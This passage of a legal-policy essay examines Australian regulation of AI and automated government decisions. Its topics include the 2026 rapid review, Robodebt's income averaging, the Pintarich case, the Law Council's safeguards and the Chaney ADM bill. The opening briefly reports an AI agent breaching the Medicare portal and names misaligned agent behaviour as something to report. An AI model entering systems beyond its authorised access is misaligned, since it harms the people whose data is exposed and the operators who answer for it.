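White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures. This is some evidence that concern for reputation can discipline a prominent company, but a less prominent one might have kept quiet. On the Law Council's reasoning, the failures of detection and penalties support imposing duties in advance on agents that can reach other people's computers, but they have little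 bearing on the shop's chatbot.

### The rapid review of November 2026

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The prime minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted, but it did not publish the findings or the report. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well Services Australia protected the portal, or how candid the reviewers were about it.

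Two of the proposals address weaknesses the breach exposed. The third recommendation is that government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Outsiders would then detect problems sooner, provided the developer had noticed them. The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

Australia has had an offence of this kind for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not need to show that senior managers knew. This design suits AI because prosecutors would not have to find a guilty mind inside the company. Parliament could not simply copy it, however, because the bribery offence depends on a wrong by a person or company, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime. A new offence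 might instead cover conduct by an agent that would be criminal if a person did it. An "adequate procedures" defence would also push companies to take precautions beforehand, so the offence would partly serve as a safety standard, although it would still penalise companies only after the event.

Accepting the recommendations did not create either measure. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review contains no new duty to report and no start date. The planned incident reporting for frontier developers also needs legislation. The "failure to prevent" offence is further off, since the government has agreed only to look at options.

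## Safeguards for automated decisions and human rights

Someone in dispute with a welfare agency relies on administrative law, because consumer law is little help. The Law Council feared that agencies were automating decisions faster than Parliament was adapting administrative law, and its main example was Robodebt.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Centrelink, the federal welfare service, calculates many benefits from a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office holds income figures for the whole year. According to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt*, the Robodebt scheme automatically matched the two agencies' data and used "a crude method of income averaging" to raise debts. It treated income as if it had been earned evenly over the period, regardless of when people had worked.

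Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. (These are simplified figures, not Centrelink's rates.) A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so $600 is the correct payment. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that figure she should have received only $200 a fortnight, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for $5,200 that she doesn't owe.

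Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular work. A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at $1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt used no AI, as the Law Council of Australia told the Senate committee in 2024. It harmed people by applying a bad rule to a huge number of them with too little human checking. A law limited to AI would therefore not cover systems like it.

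### When is a computer's output a decision?

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised a more basic problem. The tax office sent Pintarich a letter that a computer had generated after an official keyed details into a template. The letter appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, by paying a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office then said it had never agreed to waive the remaining interest.

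Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, as well as some outward expression of it, and that no official had gone through that process. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with technology, and that agencies should not be able to disown letters that look like decisions.

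The case left doubt about whether automated decisions fall under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, one of the main routes for challenging federal decisions in court. Australian Public Law's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) explains that an official who uses software as a guide still makes a decision under the majority's test. A system that acts alone probably does not make one, which may give agencies a "perverse incentive" to remove the official.

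Some statutes, including social security law, narrow this gap by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, and courts can also restrain unlawful government action under the Constitution. But a person whose case falls under a statute without such a provision may have to argue that there is a decision to review before getting to the merits.

The Law Council of Australia wanted humans to scrutinise automated conclusions properly, so that those conclusions would count as decisions in law (115). It also quoted an Australian Human Rights Commission proposal to amend federal law so that "decision" expressly includes automated decisions (114). The Commission's solution is more dependable because, even if the law requires human scrutiny, an official might approve hundreds of results a day without reading them, and it would remain unclear whether those results were legally decisions.

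Courts are unlikely to solve all of this alone. Huggins (2021) argued in *Addressing disconnection* that both legal doctrine and regulation need to change, partly because courts emphasise a human mental process, which fits poorly with systems that have little or no human input.

### The safeguards in paragraph 109

The Law Council had already set out its main safeguards in 2022 in *Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation*, written for a taskforce in the prime minister's department. The paper dealt first with agencies' use of AI and automated decision-making under federal legislation, and then with regulation more generally. The Law Council accepted that automation can make government more efficient and consistent. Paragraph 109 of the 2023 submission repeats the paper's recommendations, and the table applies them to the student's debt notice.

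| Safeguard | What it would have done about the $5,200 notice |
|---|---|
| Audit of all current and proposed uses | Shown ministers that software was raising debts from averaged income |
| Express authority in statute, in standard wording | Made Parliament consider whether a computer should raise debts |
| Suitability assessment before use | Compared test cases with payslips and found the false debt |
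| Continuing governance by a multidisciplinary team | Noticed that people were successfully disputing debts, and reported the fault |
| Publication of the arrangement and the assessment | Let welfare lawyers find the averaging rule and challenge it |
| Notice to the person of significant automation | Told the student that software had produced the debt |
| Reasons a human can explain, from a full audit trail | Shown her an income of $1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing |
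| Review, preferably by a human inside the agency | Let an official check her payslips and cancel the debt |

The suitability assessment is the most valuable of these safeguards, because it could have stopped Robodebt before anyone received a letter. Requiring express authority for automated decisions would have helped least, because social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions when Robodebt began. The scheme was unlawful because it raised debts from averaged income, and a clause authorising the computer would not have exposed that.

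Notice, reasons and review depend on people having the time and confidence to object, and they correct only one case at a time. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the federal review tribunal, ruled that several Robodebt debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the same method to calculate other people's debts.

An outside body with power to inspect the whole system could have acted on those rulings. The Law Council of Australia supported the Royal Commission's proposal for a regulator to monitor and audit automated decision-making for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use (118). The Council said a broader AI regulator could do this if it had enough resources. It also wanted humans to conduct regular random audits (117).

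### Models whose reasoning nobody can trace

An agency can apply all of these safeguards to a fixed formula. They are harder to apply to machine-learning models, whose outputs depend on very large numbers of learned values that no official can read as rules. The Law Council proposed in paragraph 113 that manufacturers and organisations be required to avoid ADM algorithms whose decision-making they cannot assess or test.

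Taken alone, that would permit many opaque models, because an agency can test a model without tracing its reasoning, for instance by changing only the postcode on an application to see whether the answer changes. But paragraph 109 also requires a statement of reasons based on "a full audit trail of the decision-making path", which most large models cannot supply. A chatbot's explanation for refusing a visa may be convincing but have little to do with what caused the refusal.

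In 2024 the Law Council of Australia conceded that it may be difficult for AI to "justify" a decision. It suggested compulsory risk assessments and meaningful human review, and said that perhaps only humans should make the most consequential decisions. Together, these positions would probably prevent agencies from letting opaque models make final decisions, though the Law Council did not put it that plainly.

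Discretion creates a similar difficulty, even with simple software. Parliament often gives officials discretion so they can respond to unusual circumstances, and a program that applies the same criteria to everyone defeats that purpose. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) warns agencies that Senate committees will look for this problem when a bill authorises ADM. The committees will also check whether the agency consulted the Attorney-General's Department. This scrutiny is useful, but it applies only to new provisions, not to systems already running.

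### Human rights as a test for regulation

Australia is a party to seven core human rights treaties. The Law Council of Australia argued that it is right to judge Australia's AI laws and policies against these treaties because Australia chose to accept their obligations (30 and 31). Treaties generally do not give people rights they can enforce in an Australian court until Parliament legislates, so they serve here mainly as a standard for ministers and drafters. Someone who goes to court over unfair treatment by an algorithm must rely on a domestic law, such as a discrimination statute.

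The clearest reason for such a test is algorithmic bias, a systematic error that produces unfair results for some groups. In *iDecide* (Perry, 2019), a Federal Court judge explained how programmers can build their own assumptions into software, and how machine learning can then reinforce them. Deleting gender or race from the data may not help. The Law Council gave the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often in their résumés.

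Courts developed administrative law's rule against bias for human decision-makers who have prejudged a case or have a stake in the result. A model has no stake, and one applicant's file will rarely show that the model treats a whole group worse. Detecting this requires data on many decisions, which an auditor can obtain far more easily than an applicant. The Law Council wanted organisations to manage data quality as well as human bias (128). In 2024 it added that affected groups should help design systems, and it was especially concerned about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

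The Law Council's preferred long-term solution was a federal human rights charter. European courts interpret data protection law in light of established rights, and the Law Council thought Australian privacy law was weaker because it lacked that support (159). Until Australia has a charter, it suggested *harm minimisation*, which means identifying the harms AI could do to people and regulating accordingly (131).

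Harm minimisation is easier to introduce than a charter of rights because it needs no new constitutional or statutory protections. But it lets officials weigh one person's harm against everyone else's convenience. If a system saves millions of people an hour each and wrongly cuts off a few hundred, the benefits may appear to outweigh the harm. A charter would require government to justify its treatment of those few hundred people.

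In May 2024 the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a federal Human Rights Act, but the government had not introduced one by the end of 2025. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which six ministers released in July 2026, does not include one either.

### Facial recognition, social scoring and courts

The Law Council thought a pause on high-risk facial recognition would be "prudent" until Parliament passed a suitable law (67). Without such a law, the Australian Federal Police and three state forces had used a database that the company Clearview AI built from social media images (63). Errors in facial recognition can also do serious harm. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his face.

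The government did not adopt a general pause on facial recognition. In December 2023 Parliament passed the Identity Verification Services Act, which regulates the government's own face-matching services. It lets organisations check a person's face against an identity document, usually with consent. It allows searches to identify an unknown person only for narrow purposes, such as protecting undercover police and witnesses. The Act fills the gap left by a 2019 bill that lapsed, but it does not regulate police who buy software like Clearview's. The Human Technology Institute's model law, which the Law Council had pointed to, would have covered facial recognition much more widely.

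*Social scoring* uses surveillance to rate citizens' conduct and reward or punish them for it. The Law Council of Australia called it a fundamental violation of privacy and reputation, and suggested considering a ban like the European Union's (68 to 70). It would still allow credit scores, because the Privacy Act regulates them and limits their use (71).

That exception shows how hard a ban is to draft, because if legal authorisation makes a score acceptable, Parliament could authorise a very intrusive one. The final European Act has a better test, prohibiting scores that lead to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the original data, or to bad treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, a school could not refuse to enrol a child because of missed loan repayments, though a bank could refuse credit because of them. Australia has no equivalent ban.

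The Law Council was firmest about courts. Apart from automated transcription, it opposed ADM and AI in courtrooms and the wider justice system, particularly where they would limit a judge's discretion (168). A prediction based on other people's past cases may have little bearing on the defendant before the court. Yet the Law Council's 2024 submission cited an Estonian "AI judge" for small claims as an example of AI's potential, although Estonia's justice ministry had already denied that it was building one.

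### What government did about Robodebt

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations concerned ADM in general. Recommendation 17.1 was for the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with clear routes to review, plain-language explanations on websites, and algorithms open to scrutiny by independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was for it to consider the oversight body.

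The Australian Government's *Government Response* of November 2023 accepted both recommendations. But the Royal Commission had only asked the government to "consider" these reforms, so acceptance did not commit it to a statute or a regulator. In a separate release, *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, ministers promised money to develop the framework, strengthen the Commonwealth Ombudsman and restore the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body.

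Some changes to review came sooner. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, and its members must identify and report systemic problems, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. This duty addresses the failure to act on Carney's rulings, although agencies still have to respond.

The framework has moved much more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. It asked, among other things, whether agencies should notify people about automated decision-making (ADM) and whether safeguards should vary with risk. In *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), the Human Technology Institute told the department that both policy and law needed reform. Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making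 reform* that other experts thought the plan lacked ambition and had skipped foundational work.

In 2026 the Australian Government said the department was still developing the framework, which would be technology-neutral and so could cover a system like Robodebt. The July priorities again listed the framework as something to develop. Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, was unimpressed by this "renewed commitment" to a reform the Royal Commission had recommended three years earlier.

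### Disclosure without explanation

Amendments that Parliament passed in 2024 require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests, including the kinds of decisions and information involved. The duty applies to federal agencies and many businesses, which fits the Law Council's view that the public and private sectors should meet similar standards of transparency and fairness (99 and 100).

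However, a privacy policy is general. The student could learn from it that an agency uses income data to raise debts automatically, but she would get no notice that this had happened to her and no explanation of how the agency reached $5,200. In November 2023, the Australian Government said there "will also be a right" to request meaningful information about such decisions. By 2026, it was describing that right as a proposal under consideration.

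A government policy in force since September 2024 also requires most agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. The Australian Electoral Commission's statement, for example, describes where the commission does and does not use AI in running elections. A revised policy added impact assessments for some uses from December 2025. In 2023 the Law Council had recommended considering a similar assurance framework from New South Wales (102). But these rules are administrative, so they give individuals no right to sue, and they may not cover a simple formula like Robodebt's because they are about AI.

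### Aged care and the 2026 bill

The lack of a general law mattered in aged care, where for most of a year staff could not override an automated tool's decisions on older people's home support, even when they thought the decisions were wrong. The Ombudsman opened an investigation and the Senate pressed for a change. The government then allowed overrides, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). A right to human review does little good if the reviewer cannot change the decision, and paragraph 109 does not expressly give reviewers that power.

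Chaney, an independent, introduced her bill on 7 September 2026. It would require transparency about automated decision-making, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both Royal Commission recommendations. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, adds that the bill would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, and private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

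Chaney said over 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with government automating decisions about them. She consulted constituents in only one electorate, so the survey is weak evidence of national opinion, and the aged care case is a better argument for the bill.

Public lawyers have also questioned how much external review can do. Australian Public Law's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025), which discusses fears of a "Robodebt 2.0", describes the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's case for stronger managerial controls inside agencies. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If reviews take longer as a result, people will live with wrong decisions for longer, and an agency's checks before using a system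 will matter more.

Welfare penalties are an immediate test of those checks. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving training, but advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. Under paragraph 109, the department would have had to publish a suitability assessment, which would have let outsiders judge the repairs.
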